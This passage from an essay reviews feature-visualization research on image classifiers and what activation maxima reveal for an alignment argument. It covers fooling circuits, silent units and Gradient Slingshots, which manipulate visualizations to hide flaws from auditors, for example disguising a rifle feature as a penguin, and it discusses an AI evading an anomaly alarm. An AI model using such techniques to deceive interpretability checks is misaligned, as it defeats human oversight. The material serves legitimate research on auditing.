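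The pictures were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet. The code describes images using CaffeNet's own late features, so the search has only a few of that network's layers left to exploit. Networks with other designs may have detected things that this code could not represent.

The team also tried to activate two units at once by maximizing the sum of their readouts. One unit often dominated, so the picture showed only its object. They had to penalize the gap between the two activations to get both objects. Someone who gave an AI a sum of several valued concepts to maximize might have the same problem.

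### Fixing the strength of each wave

Learned generators make it hard to tell which parts of an image came from the network being studied, and the older constraints fail on large modern classifiers. Fel and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker prior that would still work, and developed magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO).

1. Describe many ImageNet photographs as waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its crests fall.
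2. Average the magnitudes over all the photographs and keep these averages fixed.
3. Combine the fixed magnitudes with a set of phases to make an image.
4. Cut out a random part of the image, on average a quarter of it, add a little noise and measure the readout.
5. Calculate the gradient, adjust only the phases, and repeat for 256 steps.

The researchers chose phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The image cannot contain more fine detail than an average photograph, but that detail need not depict anything.

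They also removed the parts of their method one at a time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. For each version, they recorded the raw category score and the distance between each picture and real photographs of its category, measured in the network's inner layers. The mask in the first row hides regions that the search hardly changed.

| Search | Raw score | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
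| MACO with crops, noise and mask | 5.12 | 572 |
| without the mask | 5.05 | 618 |
| without the mask or crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| without the mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier steps with random transformations | 3.22 | 673 |
| Fourier steps alone | 12.4 | 736 |

Making the pictures look natural reduced the score by more than half. Fel and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off and note that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximize the readout. Fixing the magnitudes lowered the score only slightly, from 12.4 with Fourier steps alone to 11.7. Most of the loss came from requiring the image to keep its score when cropped, shifted or covered in noise. The comparison covers one network and includes no real photographs, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 5 is high or low for an ordinary picture of the category.

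Six networks that were not used to make the images gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. The MACO images therefore contain something that different networks classify the same way. Adversarial changes can also transfer between networks, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

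In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing activations. To visualize a category, they choose 50 photographs of it and record the activations in each channel at several layers. They then adjust an image until its activations have the same distribution. For each channel, they sort the activations of the image and of the photographs from lowest to highest, and penalize the squared difference between values of the same rank. An image with a repeated motif has too many high activations in some channel, so the method discourages repetition unless the photographs contain it too.

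ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, but to only 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier method's, although both of those methods maximize the category's raw score. It labelled one MACO picture made for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second. As with the hartebeest and the impala, other categories' scores can rise along with the target's. CLIP, a separate model, identified the right category for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs.

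The same tests included DeepInversion, which raises the category score while matching simpler statistics of the network's activations. Another classifier, DenseNet-121, gave every DeepInversion picture the intended label, but CLIP recognized only 10% of them, compared with 70.6% of photographs. So matching natural statistics in the network's layers does not guarantee that a separate model will recognize the picture.

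Görgün and colleagues also compared how strongly synthesized and real images activated 90 units inside ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 50 ImageNet images that activated it most and measured how often a synthesized image activated it more strongly than a real one did. A score of 0.5 would mean that the synthesized images were on a par with these top real images. The Fourier method scored 0.31, MACO 0.26 and VITAL 0.56. The average difference in activation (synthesized minus real) was −0.81 for the Fourier method, −0.97 for MACO and +0.16 for VITAL.

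Many pictures described as "what maximizes the unit" thus activate it less than photographs in the training set do. The searches that produced them were heavily restricted and stopped far below the maximum, so the pictures provide little evidence about extreme readout values. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and other settings might have reached higher activations.

VITAL's pictures are weak evidence for another reason. Its objective for a category doesn't include the category's readout. It matches the earlier layers to photographs that people labelled, so the result would show an ambulance even if the ambulance output had learned something else. The researchers can include the output by weighting each activation by its relevance to that unit. When they did this for "agaric", a mushroom, only the cap and its colour remained. They describe a trade-off between making a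 picture that people can interpret and making one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

### Sampling at a chosen activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to single maxima as such. Maximizing a readout minus a penalty, $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, gives the same image as finding the peak of

$e^{s(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$.

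The second factor acts like a probability distribution over images. Every penalty therefore encodes a rough assumption about which images are natural, and that assumption affects the resulting image.

They look for a distribution $q$ of images instead. Among all distributions whose average readout is at least some level $m$, they choose the one closest to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images drawn from $q$. Minimizing it with a multiplier $\beta$ for the condition on the readout gives $\log(q(x)/p(x)) = \beta s(x) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

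$q(x) = \dfrac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$,

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each natural image becomes more probable the higher its readout, and an image that has no probability under $p$ gets none under $q$, however high it scores.

The earlier invented readout, with one concept input and 10,000 nuisance inputs, shows how sampling differs from taking a single maximum. Its natural inputs are normally distributed, so the formula moves the centre by $\beta$ for the concept and by $0.01\beta$ for each nuisance input. Bringing the average readout to 6.9, about the best score in a million natural inputs, requires $\beta = 3.45$. A typical sample then has a concept input near 3.45, nuisance inputs that vary as much as they do in natural inputs, and a length of about 100, like any natural input. The peak of the same distribution also has a concept input of 3.45, but every nuisance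 input is exactly 0.0345 and the length is only 4.9. The peak is the most probable point, but no natural input looks like it. Zhou and colleagues call this a mismatch with the typical set.

For real images, they use a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps, as a stand-in for $p$, and push each step slightly towards a higher readout. They tested this on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent image network, and tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the best dataset examples. The average activation was 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the new method. Four people who did not know which method had made the pictures rated how clearly they conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO scored 1.9 and the new method 2.9.

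At equal activation, some images are much easier to interpret than others, and the search method determines which kind it produces. The researchers held activation at a level that real images reach, so their results don't cover higher activations.

### How much comes from the unit

Zhou and colleagues also held one feature's activation high, between about 16 and 18, while increasing a second score for how well the image matched a caption. The subject matter of the images changed. Other influences on the search, such as a caption, a penalty or a generator, can apparently determine much of what the picture shows.

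An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on making AI understandable, points out that feature visualization involves two rounds of optimization. The computer adjusts the image to raise the readout, and the researchers adjust the method, keeping the changes that make the pictures more intelligible to them. The essay compares this to a scientist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant. Such exploration is legitimate, but it can't test whether units learn features that people understand, because the researchers chose methods that made the pictures intelligible. No one has proved, either, that the fine patterns researchers try to remove play no part in how networks classify real photographs.

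In the 2016 generator study, the team chose the settings that gave the highest-quality images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

That study, from about five years before the essay, also contains the closest thing to an answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 2,000 categories, half of them ordinary ImageNet categories and half altered copies. They made the copies by cutting the images into quarters and shuffling them for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then ran the search with the same generator as before. Units trained on ordinary images mostly gave coherent objects in natural colours, while units trained on altered images gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

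If the generator alone had made the pictures coherent, the shuffled units should have produced coherent objects too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some of the structure in the picture depends on the unit. It only partly answers the criticism, because the generator could still add details that don't affect the unit's activation, and the test never compared the picture with the highest-scoring image outside the generator's range. A recognizable picture shows that the unit responds to the concept, but an image without the concept might score higher, and the FlexiViT scores suggest that one often would.

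Priors can also conceal faults. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that their diffusion model may favour natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the network. A prior that filters out bad maxima is therefore unsuitable for checking whether an AI's readout has them.

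### Units with several sides

Even when maximization produces a faithful image, it is only one image, and many units respond to more than one kind. Some respond to a single concept that can look several ways. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to various kinds of balls, but a plain search shows only some of them. Rewarding the search for producing several different images, the method that exposed the dog-fur neuron, brings out the others. This reward can also introduce unrelated details such as eyes or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

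Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fragmentary pictures reflect variety in the training photographs. For "school bus", "tabby cat" and three other categories, activation maximization had not produced the whole object in a standard view. Standard views were also rare in the training photographs, at 2% for school buses and 3% for tabbies, compared with 31% for table lamps. They moved the standard views into separate categories and trained a new network. Maximizing the units for the new categories produced a complete bus with wheels and windows and a cat standing to face the viewer, while the units for the old categories still produced fragments. However, the new network had to distinguish whole buses from other pictures of buses, so its training favored learning the layout.

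This weakens the claim that scattered fragments show a concept breaking down under optimization. If most training photographs of a category are close-ups, the unit learned roughly texture without an outline, and the maximum matches what it learned. An AI that maximized a readout that responds to several versions of a concept could still cause trouble by filling the world with the highest-scoring version and dropping the rest, much as the plain search drops most kinds of ball.

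Polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, are a more serious rival explanation, because they have no single concept that their maximum could contain or lack. Some researchers have therefore moved from single neurons to features found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of many directions, with only a few active for any one input. Ideally, each direction represents one concept.

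### Sparse features in image generators

If mixed units were the only problem, these cleaner features should have recognizable maxima. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared the two kinds at one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates images from captions. For each feature, they searched for its maximum at up to three of the denoising steps where it was most active. The search adjusted the compressed image that the generator works on, with random shifts and penalties to keep it within a normal range. It started from an image that the model generated while they artificially boosted the feature.

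Raw channels gave muddled results. One produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Its activation reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. Another produced butterfly shapes at one step and noise at others, with an activation of 11.7 compared with a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. The searches clearly raised the activations, and the researchers describe the results as adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions.

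Several sparse features did better. One gave coloured strokes from top left to bottom right at every step and from every starting image. Its dataset examples had no object in common, only a diagonal composition. The concept was still there even though the activation peaked at 10.6, about three times the usual maximum of 3 to 4. Another feature gave a human figure at two of its three steps, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4, but only plain images at the third, where activation reached 1.8. The researchers also recovered features for roses, cables and waterfall foam. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) likewise maximized a sparse feature for golf balls in an image classifier and got round objects with a golf ball's texture.

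The comparison with raw channels is imperfect because the researchers tuned the constraints by eye, separately for each kind of feature, and kept the better of two noise settings for each feature. They also judged the pictures informally. Noise was still reachable in that layer, and every search they tried without the boosted starting image ended in it, even for sparse features. The boosted image didn't always supply the concept, though, since boosting the diagonal feature gave grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal.

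The image for another feature first showed a muddy, crowd-like texture, then showed cables when the researchers strengthened the random shifts and a penalty on abnormal values. Dataset examples also contained cable-like structures, so the second image probably better reflected what the feature normally detects. Isolating a feature isn't enough by itself, either. The DINOv3 features that scored 1.9 under MACO were also sparse features, and their images often showed the familiar high-frequency patterns.

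## Tests of whether extreme images show what a unit normally does

The people who rated pictures of DINOv3's features judged how clearly the pictures conveyed a shared concept, but a clear picture can still misrepresent what its unit normally responds to. Researchers can test this by showing people the picture and asking them to predict how the unit will respond to ordinary photographs. If the image that maximizes a readout contains the concept the readout normally tracks, people who have seen it should predict well. Between 2020 and 2023, a group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, ran three such studies. Some of the same researchers then looked inside the networks to see whether synthetic images raise a readout in the same way that photographs do.

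### Picking the photograph that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested pictures made with the method from the Distill article *Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that the method was designed around.

In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated one channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The same screen showed two photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range on ImageNet and one from the bottom, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others. After each answer, the participant learned whether it was right.

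In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to 50%, the result of guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72 ± 4% with synthetic references and 91 ± 3% with photographs. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. When the reference was a single strongly activating image, which is how many publications present a unit, accuracy was 64 ± 5% for synthetic images and 73 ± 4% for photographs.

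Guessing is right half the time, so these percentages overstate how much people learned. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of $p$ means they knew the answer in a fraction $2p - 1$ of trials. By this rough measure, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. In the second experiment, they knew it in 44% and 82%, respectively.

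These results count against the strongest form of the inference from pictures to AI goals. If the pictures usually contained nothing of the concept, people could not have used them to recognize photographs that the unit responds to. However, the pictures came from searches with random shifts and other constraints. The experiment didn't include static from an unconstrained search, which would presumably have been much less useful.

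One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, since participants had to match them to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to explain what it does with natural inputs. That is fair for their purposes, but if a search found something that drives the unit and never appears in photographs, the picture would score badly even though it accurately showed the extreme. So the test measures how closely the extreme resembles ordinary behaviour, and a low score doesn't mean that the picture is inaccurate.

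The researchers also tested whether published pictures come from unusually interpretable units. They compared units that the Distill article had singled out as interpretable with units picked at random, and found only a small difference that was not statistically significant. However, participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the pictures were, and the researchers said they were often surprised that people had found the right answer. People may sometimes have matched a colour or texture without identifying a concept.

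### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

Synthetic images might instead help by separating what drives a unit from what merely appears alongside it in photographs, as with the bird and the branch. A year later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested whether people can use synthetic images this way.

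In one experiment, researchers took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels on a side. They tried every position for the square to find the one that reduced the activation most and the one that reduced it least. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that still activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should choose the version where the eye is visible.

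The team recruited 323 people online and had two of its own members do the same task. For each of five kinds of reference image, it collected answers from 50 online participants, who saw only that kind.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
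| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the version where the square covers the least varied part of the picture, such as blue sky, was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the version that leaves the main object most visible.

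The test left little room for differences in accuracy, because people with no references scored 60% and the researchers who designed the task reached at most 73%. A large square is also an imprecise way to remove a feature. Accuracy varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect. The test could therefore have missed a modest advantage for synthetic images, but probably not a large one.

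The occlusion results do not support the assumption that a maximizing image shows exactly what drives a unit and nothing else. If it did, a bizarre image would be strong evidence that something bizarre drives the unit. The results make both reassuring and bizarre images less reliable evidence of what the unit normally does.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

The search methods were developed on GoogLeNet, an old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-picking task on nine networks. These included two vision transformers, the modern classifier ConvNeXt, two networks trained in the style of CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of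 those answers passed the quality checks.

Photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network. People's accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all of them, and bigger networks or bigger datasets didn't raise it. With synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate classifiers. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial changes helped people substantially more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped more.

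The search method may account for some of the decline on newer networks. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity reward for each unit, but otherwise used a procedure that others had tuned for GoogLeNet. They also note that no method was generally accepted for vision transformers.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but replaced the two middle photographs, which had come from the very ends of the unit's range, with less extreme ones from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it kept falling as the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles.

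The test would be unfair if the photographs that activate a unit most formed a separate group, with different content from those just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. They concluded that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour was quite limited, even after they had seen its top photographs.

I think this affects the first premise of the alignment argument, that the readout tracks the concept on ordinary inputs, more than the later ones. An engineer looking for a "human flourishing" direction would probably check a candidate by reading its highest-scoring examples. If people can't infer from an image unit's top examples what its top one percent looks like, the engineer might approve a readout that tracks something else over most of its range, even if nobody optimizes anything.

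### Fooling circuits

These experiments compare extreme images with a unit's ordinary behaviour in unmodified networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the two are unrelated, to find out how much they can differ. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data.

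Their *fooling circuit* is a small group of connected units that they add to a trained classifier. Suppose the classifier has a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. The circuit also needs a detector $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. Three more units combine them:

$B = \max(0,\; D - kE)$

$C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k)$

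$A = B + C$

Here $k$ is a number larger than any activation of the donut unit $D$ or the feather unit $F$. Suppose $k$ is 100 and, for some image, $F$ is 8 and $D$ is 1. If the image is a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B = \max(0, 1 - 100) = 0$ and $C = \max(0, 8 + 100 - 100) = 8$. The output of $A$ is then 8, the same as $F$. If the image comes from a search, $E$ is 0, so $B = 1$ and $C = \max(0, 8 - 100) = 0$, and the output of $A$ is 1, the same as $D$. A search to maximize $A$ therefore gets its gradient from the donut unit at every step and ends with a picture of a donut, although in photographs $A$ responds to feathers and not to donuts.

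The detector's task is easy because the search starts from noise, and neither the noise nor any later image looks like a photograph. The detector, a six-layer network trained on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images saved at various stages of searches, classified 99.49% of new images correctly. It worked equally well on searches that left out the usual random shifts and rotations.

The researchers attached a circuit to every output of GoogLeNet so that maximizing a category's output produced the picture for the category 100 places later in the list. The network's accuracy on ImageNet went from 69.1% to 68.7%. On two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's categories, the altered network gave the same answer as the original for 99.5% and 98.6% of images. The researchers also replaced the donut unit with a filter that matched a chosen image,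 which made the unit's visualization the Mona Lisa.

The experiment doesn't establish the highest value of $A$ over all possible inputs. $A$ equals the feather readout on inputs the detector classifies as photographs and the donut readout on all others, so its maximum is the higher of the two readouts' maxima on their respective inputs. A search starting from a photograph of a feather would at first increase the feather readout. Once the detector stopped classifying the image as a photograph, $A$ would switch to the donut readout and probably drop, and the search might stall there. The circuit determines where a search from noise will end, which may not be the maximum of $A$.

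### Silent units

The team's other construction needs no detector. It relies on the searches on an ordinary ResNet-50 having reached far higher activations than any photograph did. Görgün and colleagues measured the opposite with the same network design, presumably because their searches used different settings. For each unit in a layer, the team added a second unit with a threshold so high that it outputs exactly zero for every photograph. The second unit's weights combine the original unit's pattern with a much stronger, unrelated pattern.

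An invented example shows why this works. Let $p$ be the amount of the original pattern in an image and $q$ the amount of the unrelated one, and let the altered readout be

$p + \max(0,\; p + 5q - 20)$.

If photographs never have more than 10 of $p$ or 2 of $q$, the second term is zero for all of them, and the readout is just $p$. A search that starts from zero raises only $p$ at first, because $q$ has no effect. When $p$ passes 20, twice the most found in any photograph, the second term takes effect. After that, each step adds two and a half times as much $q$ as $p$, and the picture fills with the unrelated pattern.

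In the real network, the team made the synthetic images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. It then repeated the method on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The gap between photographs and synthetic images was smaller in this network, and a few photographs activated units more strongly than the synthetic images did, so the team had to set a lower threshold. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

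I find the silent unit more worrying than the fooling circuit because it has weights and a threshold like any other unit in the network. Training would not correct it, since it outputs zero on every training image and so receives no gradient. But nothing in training favors creating a silent unit that systematically distorts the maximum, and the researchers inserted theirs by hand. Their results show that a readout can be correct on every photograph and still represent something else when its activation is maximized, but not how often this happens in unaltered networks.

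The silent unit also takes effect only when a search pushes activation beyond natural levels. Geirhos and colleagues list this among their limitations, since a visualization method that stopped at a lower activation might avoid the unrelated pattern. Likewise, an AI that sought only readout values that occur in ordinary situations would never reach that pattern, while one that maximized the readout would.

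### Gradient Slingshots

Someone who inspected the network could find these additions. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed the feature visualization without adding anything to the network, by training its existing weights a little further.

A search usually begins near a known point, such as faint random noise. Call the search's coordinates $q$ and the coordinates of the picture the manipulator wants $q^t$. In a corridor of inputs leading from the starting region to the target, the manipulator reshapes the readout into a smooth hill:

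$C - \dfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q^t - q\rVert^2$

The gradient of this hill is $\gamma(q^t - q)$, which points at the target from anywhere in the corridor. With step size $\epsilon$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, 50 steps cover more than 99% of the distance. This proof holds for plain gradient ascent with no penalties or random shifts, but the method also worked in experiments that used them.

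The extra training rewards the readout for having the right gradient at points sampled from the corridor, while penalizing any change in the layer's activations on real images. Between 0.1% and 10% of a large dataset was enough to preserve the original behaviour.

The team altered a ResNet-50 so that maximizing its "wolf spider" output produced a picture resembling a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The picture had the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but did not reproduce the arrangement of the original photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Pushing harder for the new picture reduced accuracy further, and past some point made the picture worse.

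Larger networks were easier to alter. The team tried to replace the image for "cat" with a goldfish in 16 networks of different sizes, using a set of small pictures. Accuracy fell by 51 percentage points in one of the smallest networks and by only about 2 in the largest. This fits the idea that a network with more spare capacity can behave one way on real images and in an unrelated way on other inputs.

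Someone might manipulate a feature's visualization to hide a flaw in a model. In one example, the researchers trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP and deliberately mislabelled assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualized the network's features might notice a rifle feature pushing towards the answer "no weapon". After the researchers manipulated the visualization, it showed a gentoo penguin, although the feature still picked out rifles as well as before.

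Looking at real photographs exposed the manipulation. For the rifle direction, the top 100 images before and after the manipulation overlapped heavily and contained no penguins. The top images for the wolf spider output were still nearly all spiders, but the highest-scoring test image was now a Dalmatian, so the high-activation region created outside the natural images had affected at least one of them. Dataset examples aren't a complete defence either, because, as Bareeva and colleagues note, an earlier group led by Nanfack had fine-tuned networks to change the dataset examples instead.

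Slingshots changes where a search ends. Its training sets the gradient of the unit's activation but, in the main version, doesn't constrain the activation itself, so other inputs may activate the unit more strongly than the penguin. It shows that the maximum an experimenter finds can be changed separately from the unit's ordinary behaviour. The starting point might matter just as much for an AI that plans by improving on its first ideas, but such an AI might not start from anything as predictable as noise.

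### Different routes to a high readout

In the fooling circuit, synthetic images and photographs activate the same unit through different paths. Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether something similar happens in a normal network. If the synthetic image for "cat" raises the cat output the way a photograph of a cat does, the two should activate much the same units in earlier layers.

They used an unaltered GoogLeNet and its final outputs, where the intended meaning of each unit is known. They chose ten categories at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and discarded any the network misclassified. In each layer they compared the activations caused by two images using Spearman's correlation, which measures whether the two images rank the layer's activations in the same order. Two reference values set the scale. One is the average correlation between photographs of the same category,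 $r_{\text{same}}$, and the other is the average between photographs of different categories, $r_{\text{diff}}$. If $r_{\text{syn}}$ is the correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same category, the score is

$\dfrac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$.

A score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic cat and a photographed cat as similarly as it processes two photographed cats, and 0 means it processes them no more similarly than a photographed cat and an aeroplane.

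The score was around 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers, which detect edges and colours, would not matter much, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in those features. But the low scores continued into the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting object parts. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

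A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail in this way, so the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet category. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of unfamiliar thing were much more similar in their activations, as a pair, than a synthetic image and a photograph of the same familiar thing. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, though synthetic images may be far more unfamiliar than those photographs.

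I have some doubts about the exact numbers. In early layers, photographs of the same category are barely more similar to each other than photographs of different categories, so the score divides by a small number and becomes noisy. The researchers dropped layers where that number was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve. The comparison also seems to treat every position in the image separately, since the first layer alone contributes over 800,000 values. Photographers tend to put the cat in the middle, while a synthetic image often scatters cat parts across the frame. The same features in different places would count as a mismatch, so part of the gap between synthetic images and photographs could come from layout.

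Despite these doubts, this evidence bears more directly on the alignment argument than anything else in the section, because nobody designed this network to mislead. It suggests that extreme readouts come from combinations of middle-layer features that photographs of the object don't produce. That is consistent with a readout that responds to things other than the concept, and also with a search that moved away from natural inputs. The concept may still be present in the synthetic image, since the late layers, which detect the most complex features, respond to it somewhat as they do to the real object.

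Dataset examples always pass this test because they are photographs, so the network processes them as it processes photographs. Görgün and colleagues' pictures probably pass too, since their method copies the activations of real photographs layer by layer. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an image explains the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cows that always stand on grass. A unit that responds only to the grass could have a lifelike picture of a cow in a field as its visualization, and that misleading picture would pass the test.

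Someone could try to use the difference as an alarm, ignoring a readout whenever activity in the layers below is unlike their activity on natural inputs. The 99.49% detector suggests that this would catch ordinary feature visualizations, but the images it caught came from searches that weren't optimized to evade it. An AI rewarded for producing a high readout without triggering the alarm would search for inputs that do both, and when Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier to reject fooling images, evolutionary search kept producing new ones.

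### What the maximum leaves undetermined

Better searches might fix some of these problems, so Geirhos and colleagues asked whether any method based on maxima could be guaranteed to work. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1. The researcher receives perfect visualizations, meaning the images where $f$ is lowest and highest and its values there, and uses them to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

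If we always guess that a unit's response $f(x)$ to an image $x$ is halfway between its minimum and maximum, we are wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no other strategy has a better guarantee. For any method of prediction and any unit, there is another unit of the same general kind, with exactly the same visualizations, for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds if we know only that the unit belongs to a neural network. It also holds if we know that the network was trained to fit data perfectly, that the unit is piecewise linear, or that its response only ever rises (or only ever falls) as its inputs increase. We can't even reliably tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

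The proof needs only two simple functions. Let the input be one number between 0 and 1, with the lowest value, 0, at the input 0 and the highest value, 1, at the input 1. One function stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. Both have the same lowest and highest points, but at the midpoint one is 0 and the other is 1. Whatever number we predict there, it will be wrong by at least a half for one of them. (The flat stretches mean that the extremes aren't unique, but giving them a very slight tilt would fix that and change the answer very little.)

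Extreme images can fail to identify even a weighted sum. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The readouts $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their minimum at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum at $(1, 0)$, with the same values, but at $(1, 1)$ the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This ambiguity comes from capping each pixel separately. If the search penalizes the length of the image instead, its maximum is a picture of the weights, as in the linear case worked through earlier, and the readout can be recovered. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about weighted sums in a remark. They also find that prediction becomes possible for functions known to change slowly enough, for linear functions of one input, and for constants.

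The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with people's 82% accuracy in Borowski's experiment. The experiment also required less of people, since the two photographs came from opposite ends of the range. People's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the units that networks actually learn, and they would then do well on those units and badly on others they rarely or never see. The theorem rules out only a guarantee based on the maximum alone. The same argument applies to dataset examples, because two functions can share their top ten inputs and differ everywhere else. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs, and it wouldn't apply to a method that added other information about the unit.

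There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues compared how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of a search with how well people had understood each unit in the 2023 study. People tended to understand units better when the search was straighter, with an absolute correlation of 0.36. Straightness measured over the whole search showed no relationship with understanding, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

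The theorem concerns what the maximum reveals about ordinary behaviour. The alignment argument needs the reverse inference, because Byrnes's engineers would know the ordinary behaviour and want to know about the maximum. A shorter result behind the fooling circuit covers this case. If the inputs a search passes through never overlap with natural ones, then for any two readouts there is a network that matches one on natural inputs and the other along the search. So a network can behave well on every natural input and the search can still end in almost any way. The result only shows that such networks exist, though, and training doesn't choose among networks at random. Geirhos and colleagues think their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but say that estimating how likely they are would require solving some very large open problems in learning theory.

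## Classifiers whose maximum does look like the concept

Geirhos and colleagues had to rebuild their networks by hand to make the maxima unrelated to ordinary behaviour. Changing how a network learns can have the opposite effect. Since 2019, researchers have trained classifiers whose maxima are pictures that people recognize, even when found by a plain search with no blurring, random shifts or image generator. This is the strongest evidence against the third premise of the alignment argument, that the concept is absent where the readout is extreme.

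### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make its average error on the training photographs small. *Adversarial training* makes the error small on the worst version of each photograph within a fixed distance:

$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \right]$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a change to the pixels and $L$ the network's error. In the inner maximization, an adversary chooses the change no longer than $\varepsilon$ that most increases the error, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses the weights that make this error smallest. In practice, the computer alternates between following the gradient for a few steps to find a damaging change to each photograph and updating the weights so that the network gives the right label anyway.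 The result is a robust classifier.

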